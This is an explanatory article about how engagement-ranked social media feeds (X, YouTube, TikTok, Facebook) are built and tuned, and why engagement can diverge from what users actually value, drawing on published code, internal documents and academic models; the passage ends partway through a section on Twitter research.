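# Engagement optimisation in recommender systems: outrage, and what users say they want

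## What is claimed about engagement-ranked feeds

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, and in what order, from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Amazon uses such systems to recommend products, and Netflix uses them to recommend films. On Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023), a recommender system fills the feed, the scrolling column of posts or videos that users see when they open the app. Most of these feeds rank posts largely by predicted engagement. Engagement here means recorded behaviour towards a post, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and the time a user stays on it (dwell time).

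Critics say that ranking posts by engagement amplifies outrage and gives people something other than what they say they want. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, summarise the worry that ranking by predicted views and clicks may favour posts that are sensational, flatter a reader's identity or set groups against each other. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, note that some policymakers have responded by banning personalisation outright or by promoting the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* credits engagement ranking with helping people find relevant information, and also reports that it is blamed for stoking division and making people addicted to their phones.

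### From newest-first to ranked feeds

Online shops had recommender systems well before social networks did. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, both using a simple rule like "customers who bought this also bought that". Social media companies made little use of the idea until the 2010s. Their early feeds showed users posts from the accounts they followed. Share and retweet buttons then let posts spread from follower to follower and "go viral" without any ranking. Most recently, platforms began selecting posts by predicted engagement, whether or not the user follows the poster, and TikTok has taken this furthest. Most platforms mix all of these methods.

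Facebook's News Feed dates from 2006. In Fortune (2016), an early employee recalled that people inside the company talked about the feed as a "newspaper" about the world around each user. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016) dates the first algorithm for ordering status updates to 2009. By 2010 Facebook was using EdgeRank, a formula engineers had written by hand. It raised a post's priority if the user had recently interacted with the poster and if engineers expected that type of post to do well (photos above text, for instance), and lowered it as the post aged. Posts appeared roughly newest first, but an older post from a close friend could still come out on top. Machine learning soon replaced the formula, and MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* put the number of weighted factors in the new system at close to 100,000. Twitter and Instagram moved to ranked feeds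 in 2016. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions.

The companies publicly justified ranking by saying that people could not keep up with their feeds. Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* reported Facebook's figures from 2013, which were a median of 1,500 stories a day that a user could see and about 300 that the feed showed. Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) told users that they missed 70 percent of their feeds on average. A newest-first feed works badly at such volume. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* explains that the supply of posts grows with the platform while a user's free time does not, and that anyone who wants a large audience has a reason to post constantly to stay at the top. Facebook (2021) complained that acquaintances who post all the time bury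 the posts of the people a user is closest to.

Those arguments support ranking by something, but not necessarily by engagement. Netflix, for example, for a time ranked films by the number of stars, out of five, that it predicted a user would give them. Companies choose engagement because of money and what they can measure. A social media company funded by advertising earns more when people come back often and stay long. In AFP's *Facebook tunes ranking of stories in news feeds* (2013), Facebook said that it works out the most relevant feed and then creates advertising slots in it, much as a newspaper or a television programme might. Nobody can measure whether showing a user one particular video makes them more likely to have the app next year, but a click or a reply arrives within seconds, and the company gets such feedback on every post it shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay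 therefore calls engagement a proxy for companies' actual goals, and adds that developers know its limits and combine it with other considerations.

Twitter's announcement of its ranked timeline closely linked serving users with increasing engagement. The announcement, *Never miss important Tweets from people you follow*, promised users the posts they were most likely to care about and reported as good news that people who had tried the feature tweeted and retweeted more. The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines* described the same change as an attempt to gain users, attract advertisers and improve the company's finances.

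### What users do, what they say and what they value

Suppose a woman sees a stranger's post in her feed mocking the striking nurses at her local hospital. She reads it twice, opens the replies, writes an angry one, and spends the afternoon wishing she had never seen the post. The platform has recorded several minutes of dwell time, a click and a reply, so by those measures the post was a success.

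Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person seems to want, judging by behaviour. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. When a user engages with a post, her revealed preference, read naively, is for more posts like it, but she may later say she wants fewer. Facebook now collects both kinds of information. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that the ranking infers interests from what people like, comment on and watch, and introduces a tool in which users can type what they want to see more or less of.

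Both differ somewhat from user-endorsed value, which is the worth a user would, on reflection, give to what the feed showed. A week later the woman may be glad she saw the post because it led her to donate to the nurses' strike fund, in which case her answer on the afternoon she saw it understated its value to her. People also misremember, answer surveys in ways that make them look good, or ask for serious news that they then never read. Stated preferences are therefore imperfect evidence of endorsed value, though often the best available.

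Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, and it usually blames a person or group. An example is a photograph of a car parked across a wheelchair ramp, posted with the number plate visible and a caption calling the driver disgusting. Out-group animosity is hostility towards a group one does not belong to, which in most of the research is the other political party. A Democrat who posts that all Republicans are liars is expressing it. The two often occur together, but a Republican who is furious at a corrupt Republican mayor shows outrage without out-group animosity. There can also be animosity with hardly any outrage, as in a sneering joke about how the other side dresses.

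Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other one. It describes feelings about the parties, not the content of posts. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. The gap grows to 60 if their rating of the other party falls to 15, but also if their rating of their own party rises to 80 and they feel no new hostility towards the other.

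### Three separate questions

Public argument about engagement-ranked feeds tends to treat three questions as one. The first is whether a ranked feed shows more outrage than some other ordering of posts would, the second is whether users endorse what the ranking selects, and the third is whether seeing it changes their feelings, opinions or tastes. People often cite a study that answers one of these questions as though it had answered all three.

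Even if ranking doubled the amount of outrage in a feed, users might still endorse the result. Someone who campaigns against police violence may want to see angry posts about it and would consider a calmer feed worse. People can also regret seeing posts that contain no anger, such as cooking videos that kept them up until two in the morning, so a finding that users are dissatisfied would not show that their feeds are full of outrage.

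Whether people dislike a post also doesn't show whether it influences them. The woman in the example may resent the post about the nurses without changing her views on the strike or the people who oppose it. A man who enjoys ridicule of the other party, and would say so in a survey, may gradually come to think less of that party. Ranking may also add little outrage to what a newest-first feed would contain, with both feeds containing enough of it to affect people. A comparison between the two would then find no difference in users' attitudes, even though reading either feed had changed them.

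What a system recommends can differ from what people go on to consume, and the effect on their beliefs is a separate question. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West set out to reconcile two bodies of research on extreme content. In automated audits, a program that blindly follows recommendations ends up at increasingly partisan or conspiratorial material. Studies of real users' browsing, however, suggest that people mostly reach such material by other routes.

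### Amplification and the choice of baseline

The word "amplify" is itself a source of confusion. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, found three meanings in use: that a post reached more people than it would have under a different design, that the platform simply showed the post, or that the user never asked for it. Only the first can be used to measure the effect of ranking. In that sense, amplification is how much more often a kind of content appears under one ranking than under a named baseline.

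If angry political posts fill 10% of a chronological feed and 15% of a ranked one, the ranking amplifies them 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 times. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that they fill less of the ranked feed. The ratio doesn't show how common the posts were to begin with. A rise from 0.1% to 0.15% is also 1.5 times, but few users would notice it. The ratio also leaves out how many posts a user reads. If the ranked feed holds her attention for longer, so that she reads 60 posts a day instead of 40, she sees 9 angry posts instead of 4, which is 2.25 times as many.

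Researchers also differ in what they count. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted reach, the number of users who encountered at least one post from a given set. A post counted as encountered if half of it stayed visible for half a second. The paper set equal reach at 0%, so "50%" means 1.5 times the reach and "200%" means three times. Reach depends on how much audiences overlap. Three angry posts that each reach 100 people have a combined reach of 300 if their audiences are separate, but 100 if the same people see all three.

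The harder problem is choosing a baseline against which to measure amplification. Chronological order is the usual choice, but it favours whoever posts most. Suppose a user follows nine friends who each post once a day and one furious pundit who posts twenty times. The pundit fills 20 of the 29 places in the chronological feed, or 69%. If a ranked feed gives him half the places, it has cut his share to about 0.7 times what it was in the chronological feed, but it has amplified him five times relative to a feed that gives each of the ten accounts an equal 10%. Stray and colleagues point out that chronological feeds also have no defence against spam. On some services a chronological feed hardly makes sense, since nobody could use a list of every new video on YouTube.

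A chronological feed also depends on which accounts a user follows, and the platform has influenced that choice through its follow suggestions, search results and past rankings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* simulates 100 identical accounts, a few of which get an artificial boost in the ranking. Users sometimes follow the accounts that the ranking shows them, and after 50 rounds the favoured accounts have gained so many extra followers that they do very well in a chronological feed too. Amplification is measured against that feed, so the measure leaves out the effect of past boosts. When the current boost is small, measured amplification falls below 1, which wrongly suggests that the ranking disadvantages the favoured accounts. Even a very large boost produces little measured amplification.

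Twitter offered an unusually good comparison because in 2016 it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological timeline. But those users still saw what people with ranked timelines retweeted, so Huszár and colleagues thought their figures probably understated the effect of ranking.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, accept that there is no single correct baseline and ask researchers to name the one they use or, preferably, to compare several. Other candidates include a random selection of posts and an earlier version of the platform's own ranking. Their definition of amplification also holds user behaviour constant, to separate the effect of the ranking from that of people who like, share and write angry posts of their own accord. This is hard to do because users and publishers adapt to a new ranking, in some experiments over three to six months,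 and what they learn to post also appears in chronological feeds. Measurements taken after a week and after a year may therefore differ even if both are correct.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theoretical models can show under what assumptions engagement and endorsed value may diverge, but not how often they do. Company records reveal what engineers built a ranking to favour and what internal tests found, although either the company or a leaker chose which records to release. Studies of which posts attract engagement describe the behaviour that a ranking learns from, but not what it then shows to whom. Audits, which record what a deployed system displays and compare it with a baseline, give the best evidence of how much outrage a feed contains. Surveys provide evidence on whether users endorse that outrage. To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers need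 experiments that give randomly chosen users a different feed and then measure their attitudes. Even these experiments usually change the feeds of only a few thousand people for some weeks or months, while everyone else on the platform keeps posting for the old ranking.

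## How a feed learns from clicks, shares and dwell time

When the woman in the earlier example wrote an angry reply under the post about the striking nurses, the platform recorded her dwell time, her click and her reply. Engineers use records like these to train the model that orders her next feed. To build that feed, software gathers posts that could appear, removes the ineligible ones, and predicts how she would respond to each of the rest. It combines the predictions for each post into a ranking score, which is used to order the posts. After adjusting the order for variety, the app shows her the top posts and logs what she does with them. Engineers then retrain the model on the log, and the process repeats.

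X has published an unusual amount about this process. It released code for For You, the app's default feed, on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had promised a new release every four weeks. The code is in a public repository belonging to SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. X's notes record an expanded version on 15 May. A release on 13 August included the weights that X gives to different actions. It was 10 to 15 times the size of the earlier code, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

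### Gathering and filtering candidates

In its notes to the code, X (2026) describes two sources of posts. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, searches for posts from everyone else. It turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and turns each post into another. It then multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. If embeddings had only two numbers, a user at (0.8, 0.1) and a football post at (0.9, 0.2) would give a total of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the same user and a knitting post at (0.1, 0.9) would give only 0.17. Real embeddings are much longer, with 256 numbers even in the small demonstration model that X released in May, and none of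 the numbers has a label such as "football".

Past engagement therefore shapes the feed before ranking begins. If retrieval misses a stranger's post, the ranking formula never scores it.

Filters then drop duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts and posts she has already seen. They also drop posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. Running a large model on every remaining post takes a lot of computation, so some systems run a lighter model first. Twitter's 2023 repository, *the algorithm*, describes a "light ranker" in its notification service that cuts a huge initial pool to a size the "heavy ranker" can handle.

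*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's August code, describes how X scores a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 and shows the user 35. The 15 extra posts allow for some to fail a final check for spam, violence and other violations. X applies 26 more rules in this check when the user doesn't follow the author. It can tolerate wrongly hiding some harmless posts by strangers because the user hasn't asked to see those authors.

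### Predicting what a user will do

X predicts the user's response with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly. The transformer takes in a candidate post and the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, and outputs a separate probability for each action the user might take on the post. X's notes list fifteen such actions. Most show interest, such as liking, replying, opening a photo or following the author. Four show displeasure: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By August the code contained about sixty predictions, by the blogger's count.

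X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules from the system. Facebook's EdgeRank ranked photos above text because an engineer had decided it should. X's model learns any such preference from past behaviour, so nobody can find it by reading the code.

The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can store the scores and reuse them. The blogger found that a user who refreshes within three minutes may get another selection from the same scored pool.

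### The weighted sum

X multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the probability that this user takes a given action on this post, and w is the weight X has chosen for that action. Facebook has used a similar sum.

The weights Twitter published in 2023 are out of date but make a simple example. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose post A is a photograph of a friend's vegetable garden, and post B is a stranger's demand that cyclists pay road tax. Suppose also that the model predicts the user is five times as likely to like A as B, and six times as likely to reply to B as to A.

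| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.02 | 0.0100 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0200 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.03 | 0.4050 |
| Score | | | 0.1375 | | 0.4250 |

B scores about three times as much as A, and nearly all of its score comes from a 3% chance of a reply. With a reply weight of w, A scores 0.07 + 0.005w and B scores 0.02 + 0.03w. The scores are equal at w = 2, and B ranks higher at any weight above that.

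No term in the sum refers to anger. If Post B were a question about keeping slugs off lettuces, with the same three probabilities, it would get the same score. A high reply weight favours outrage only to the extent that outrage draws replies. When X released its code in January, an expert quoted by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that Musk does not need to write a political slant into the code if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The published formula is consistent with that argument but cannot confirm it, because what the model has learned depends on the data.

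A reply is also an ambiguous signal. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* reported on a study that compared the activity of 715 American X users with their stated values. In the study, users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but often replied to posts that did not.

The weights X released in August 2026 give replies less of an advantage. According to Social Media Today, which drew on an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, a like still counts 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply now counts 5, as does quoting a post or sending it by private message. Following the author counts 4, and copying the post's link to share it elsewhere counts 20. With these weights, post B still scores higher than post A, at 0.17 to 0.095.

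Predicted negative reactions can reverse that result. The August weights are −43 for "not interested", −31 for a block, −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. B loses its lead over A if the model predicts an extra 1 in 570 chance of a "not interested" tap, or an extra 1 in 3,100 chance of a report. Such small probabilities are hard to predict well because there are few examples of rare actions to train on. If B annoys a user but she taps none of these buttons, the model gets no negative signal, except perhaps how quickly she scrolls away.

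*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one particular viewer, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Many people were therefore wrong to conclude, after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The report weight is large partly because reports are so rare that a small weight would have no effect. Reports from other users might still affect a post through retraining or moderation.

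Dwell time has its own term, which adds 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second of viewing, assuming that the model's output is in plain seconds. A certain like would add as much as 125 seconds of viewing, but likes are never certain. Post A's 10% chance of a like adds 0.05, the same as 12.5 seconds of predicted viewing. If the predicted viewing time were 20 seconds longer for B than for A, that would add 0.08 to B's lead, slightly more than B's whole lead under the August weights.

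Twitter's 2023 formula apparently contained no dwell prediction. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* welcomed the omission because ranking by dwell time would promote trashy posts that people cannot help staring at, even if they would never share them. In October 2026, however, Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will view a post. He also announced a retrieval model, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* explained was trained to find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* noted that X had not disclosed how much influence the new models would have, and that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

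Any list of weights soon goes out of date. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 and that a like now counted 0.708. He also found labels that may cancel the points posts earn from replies if they fish for them, though he could not confirm that X had switched the labels on.

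### Adjusting the order and showing the feed

X then adjusts the summed scores. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ for an author's nth post. The furious pundit who filled 69% of a chronological feed by posting twenty times a day would lose much of that advantage. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. A further step penalises posts too similar to others already chosen.

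Some adjustments favour particular relationships or accounts. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. If post B came from such a friend, its score under the August weights would rise from 0.17 to 0.62. In the 2023 code, as CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* described, paying subscribers could have their scores doubled among people who did not follow them and quadrupled among people who did. (CSMaP is New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.)

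Advertising is the last factor to affect the order of posts. X's software sorts the ranked posts by whether advertisers would accept them next to their ads, and may move ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones.

### From the log to training labels

Suppose the app shows the user post B. The log stores the data the system had about her and the post at that moment, along with what she did next. Engineers turn this into one training example with a separate label for each action, usually 1 if she took it and 0 if she did not. If she replied without liking the post, the reply label is 1 and the like label is 0. Some actions come late, so engineers must decide how long to wait before recording a 0.

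Training then adjusts the model to make its predictions fit the labels. A common measure of misfit for a prediction p and a label y is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the model predicts a 0.03 chance that a user will reply to a post and she replies, the loss is −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. If she doesn't reply, it is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. Over many similar cases, the average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the actual frequency of replies, so if 30 out of 1,000 showings lead to a reply, training pushes the prediction towards 0.03. The labels don't record why those 30 people replied or whether they were glad they had.

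Most labels are 0, because people scroll past most posts without touching anything. A 0 for every action could mean that the user read the post carefully and enjoyed it, that it bored her, or that she never noticed it. Dwell time, which is how long the post stays on the screen, helps to tell these cases apart. Engineers can use the number of seconds as a label or convert it to a 1 if it passes some threshold. X's August code has both versions, though the yes-or-no one has a weight of zero. Dwell time lets the model learn even from people who never like or share anything.

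Dwell time is a noisy measure. Long posts take longer to read than short ones, and if a user puts her phone down to answer the door, the time she is away can count as interest in the post. A very short stay is more informative, and so is a repeated lack of response. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a model that received data on which videos it had recently shown each person. If someone had passed over a recommended video, the model ranked it lower the next time the page loaded.

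#### Position on the screen

People are more likely to act on whatever comes first. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) showed this for web search in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They secretly swapped Google's top two results, and participants still clicked more often on the result listed first.

The same bias affects feeds. Suppose 90% of users look at the first post in a feed and 30% look at the tenth, and that 10% of the people who look at a particular post reply to it. That post would get replies from 9% of users in first place and 3% in tenth. A model trained on the raw log would score the post as three times as engaging when it ranks first. It would then keep ranking posts highly partly because earlier versions of the system had put them at the top.

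Engineers can correct for this in several ways. One is to divide each response by the probability that the user saw the post, so that a reply in tenth place counts 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 times and a reply in first place counts 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1 times. Both positions then give the correct figure of 10%. This method needs a good estimate of how many people look at each position, which engineers can get by shuffling the order for a small share of users. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes another approach, used at YouTube. During training, a small separate part of the model received the position of each video, so that it absorbed the effect of position. The engineers left position out when ranking new videos.

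No correction can supply responses to posts that nobody saw. A model trained on its own past choices has little data on posts it has never shown, so platforms reserve some places in the feed for exploration. X can move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. It then logs users' responses to that post.

A feed learns from users' new actions when its model is retrained, which can happen quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, that updates the running model with new user actions within minutes. A woman who argues about a nurses' strike on Tuesday morning may see more posts about it that afternoon. Even without retraining, her reply would join the history that a model like X's uses for its next predictions.

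### What X's release leaves out

The published code shows how X uses predictions to rank posts, but much less about the predictions themselves. The model that X packaged in May is a "mini" version with two layers, and the logs that trained the full model are private. Someone with the code and the weights can calculate that post B ranks above post A given the probabilities in the table, but cannot find out what probabilities X's servers assign to real posts about cyclists, or how many angry posts the formula puts in real feeds.

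X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. The company says spammers could use the information to get around these systems, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. A post that they flag may disappear or lose reach whatever its ranking score. X is testing a page that shows some users the labels it has attached to their accounts and posts.

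Outsiders also cannot check that the published code is the code X runs. X let outside specialists in recommender systems review the code before its release, and its head of product told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker themselves. Readers on Slashdot objected that neither proves the live system uses the same settings.

### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube has changed its objective more than once. It first favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and in 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, who then ran its recommendations, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%.

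Covington and colleagues trained YouTube's ranking model to predict watch time. It learned to distinguish videos that people clicked from videos they passed over, with each click weighted by how long the person then watched. Suppose YouTube shows a video with a misleading thumbnail 100 times, and 20 people click and leave after 30 seconds. It also shows a documentary 100 times, and 5 people click and watch for 10 minutes each. Ranking by clicks would put the first video ahead. In the watch-time model, a video's value is the total seconds watched divided by the number of people who did not click. That is 600 ÷ 80, or 7.5, for the first video and 3,000 ÷ 95, or about 32, for the documentary. When clicks are rare, these values are close to the average watch time per showing, which is 6 seconds for the first video and 30 for the documentary.

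Ranking by watch time favours long videos, so one that someone half enjoys can beat a short one they love. YouTube therefore added predictions of satisfaction, some of which it trains on viewers' survey answers. Zhao and colleagues describe a ranking model that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. YouTube multiplied these predictions together, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. A very low value on one prediction therefore pulls down the whole score, whereas in a sum a high value elsewhere could make up for it.

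*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer way of retrieving YouTube videos, using a language model adapted to the task. But YouTube has published no list of weights comparable to X's, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gives satisfaction relative to watch time.

The best evidence on TikTok's score is an internal document that Ben Smith described in the New York Times in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), and that TikTok confirmed as authentic. It gives a simplified formula:

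score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected watch time, and each V is the value TikTok attaches to that outcome. The document did not give the values, and it said the real formula was more complicated. The formula has almost the same structure as X's. The main difference is in the data. TikTok fills the screen with one video at a time, so the user has to stay or swipe, and nearly every video she reaches produces a clear response. This mostly removes the problem of posts that nobody noticed.

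In January 2026, a new joint venture with a majority of American investors took over TikTok's American business and pledged to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. That changes who controls the system and what it learns from, but the announcement contained nothing about the values in the formula.

### How companies choose the weights

The model learns its probabilities from the log, but the log cannot determine whether a reply should count 13.5, 5 or 1. Companies mostly choose these weights with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions. A platform might give 1% of its users a feed with a reply weight of 13.5 and another 1% a feed with a weight of 5, then compare the two groups after two weeks. Because assignment is random, any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the weight.

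An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length, engagement and return visits per day as the measures that companies tune their feeds to raise. This tuning happens in two loops. In the inner loop, training fits the predictions to what users do. In the outer loop, engineers test different weights on those predictions and keep the ones that raise the company's measures. After hundreds of tests, the weights may favour angry posts without any engineer having intended it, provided that such posts increase visits. Engineers would drop a weight that favoured anger if it drove people away during a two-week test.

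Many harmful effects take longer than a two-week test to appear. A change might make each active user spend 1% more time on the app but also cause an extra 0.3% of users to quit each month. After two weeks, total time would be up by about 0.85%, and the test would look like a success. The gain would be gone after a little over three months, and after a year total time would be down by 2.6%. By then the company may have made dozens of other changes and be unable to tell which one caused the decline.

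Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better by comparison. The researchers concluded that Bing should judge changes by how often people come back. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found in *Focusing on the Long-term* that people who see many poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore all advertisements, a change that a short test misses. Google later halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results.

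Those studies show that companies can measure slow effects by keeping a group of users on an old version for months. Even then, the test detects only harm that affects something the company records. A user who regrets her evenings on the app but opens it every day counts as a success in both short and long tests.

Ordinary A/B tests also don't measure how writers adapt to a new ranking. If 1% of users get a feed that rewards replies, a writer sees hardly any change in her audience, so she has no reason to post more provocatively until the test is over and everyone has the new feed.

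## Theory: why engagement and endorsed value can come apart

A company that tunes its feed with A/B tests keeps the version people use more, assuming they use it more because they prefer it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this assumption can fail even at a company that ignores revenue and wants only to make its users happy. They compare such a company to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

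### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves who share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user continues to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides by weighing further posts against what else the user could do with her time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's judgement as the user's real preference, so their measure of welfare is close to user-endorsed value.

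In a simplified case, the user automatically continues after each post with probability p and otherwise closes the app, so her sessions average 1/(1 − p) posts. The time she spends on each post would be worth 0.8 to her elsewhere.

| | Chance of carrying on (p) | Value per post | Posts per session | Net value of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 |
| Feed B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 | 10 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −2 |

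Feed B gets five times as much engagement as feed A and would win an A/B test on session length, but it leaves the user worse off. If each post in feed B were worth 1, as in feed A, sessions would still last 10 posts, but the user would gain 2 from each session. The loss therefore can't be detected from session length.

This simplified user always opens the app, whatever happens in it. In the full model, the reflective self decides whether to open it and correctly predicts how a typical session will go, so nobody would open feed B. For people to be worse off for using an app, they must open it for some other reason, such as habit, a mistaken prediction or a clip from a friend. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss shared clips, which start a session before the reflective self can refuse, but they leave habits to later work.

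The full model has four quantities. The average post is worth v to the user, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. After each post there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", that the impulsive self continues regardless. A session begins with posts that the user wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average. It may go on with posts that she no longer wants, p/(1 − p) of them on average, which give her nothing and cost her W each. This gives

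net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the user wants two posts, which gain her 4 in total, and at p = 0 she stops there. At p = 0.5 she reads three posts and gains 3, at p = 0.75 she reads five and gains 1, and at p = 0.8 she reads six and gains nothing. If p rises any further, she would lose by opening the app, so she gives it up. Engineers who raised p gradually would see her engagement climb until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare her to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

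Return visits, which Bing's researchers recommended as a measure, would reveal only the last of these steps. At p = 0.75 the user has lost three quarters of her benefit and still opens the app. Return visits give earlier warning in a large population, because people whose time is worth more quit sooner. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are therefore a bad sign.

More engagement sometimes does mean more value. If p is zero and posts are worth the time they take, longer sessions mean users want more posts. A feed can also become more gripping and more enjoyable at once. If each post in the example were worth 3 + 2p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 would lengthen the session from two posts to three and raise the user's gain from 4 to 5. Beyond that point her gain would shrink, reaching zero at about p = 0.88, when sessions last between nine and ten posts.

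Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, either it is more moreish, meaning that it appeals more to her impulse to keep going, or it holds her interest for longer with posts that are each worth less. Cutting a tutorial into five parts can have the second effect without any appeal to impulse. Suppose each video takes up time worth 1 to the user. She gains 4 from a single video worth 5, but only 2.5 from five parts worth 1.5 each, and she stays five times as long. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value when no available post is very moreish and all posts are worth about the same.

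A company can't work out which case it is in from session lengths alone. It could ask users how they feel after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the feed probably has both high value and high moreishness. The company could also insert a suggested break. Users who still want to read will carry on, while those who were staying only on impulse will tend to leave. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

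Some people will disagree that reflective preferences should take priority over impulsive ones. Someone who plans to watch documentaries but relaxes with quiz clips instead may be right to relax. Experiments on self-control have tried to estimate how large the conflict is between the two kinds of preference. The model isn't specifically about anger, since a moreish post could be an insult or a recipe.

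### Which actions are evidence of value

Some actions may be better evidence of value than others. If a company knew which ones, it could rank posts accordingly. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to identify these actions using data on millions of Twitter users. Belli worked for Twitter, Milli was an intern there and Hardt was a paid consultant.

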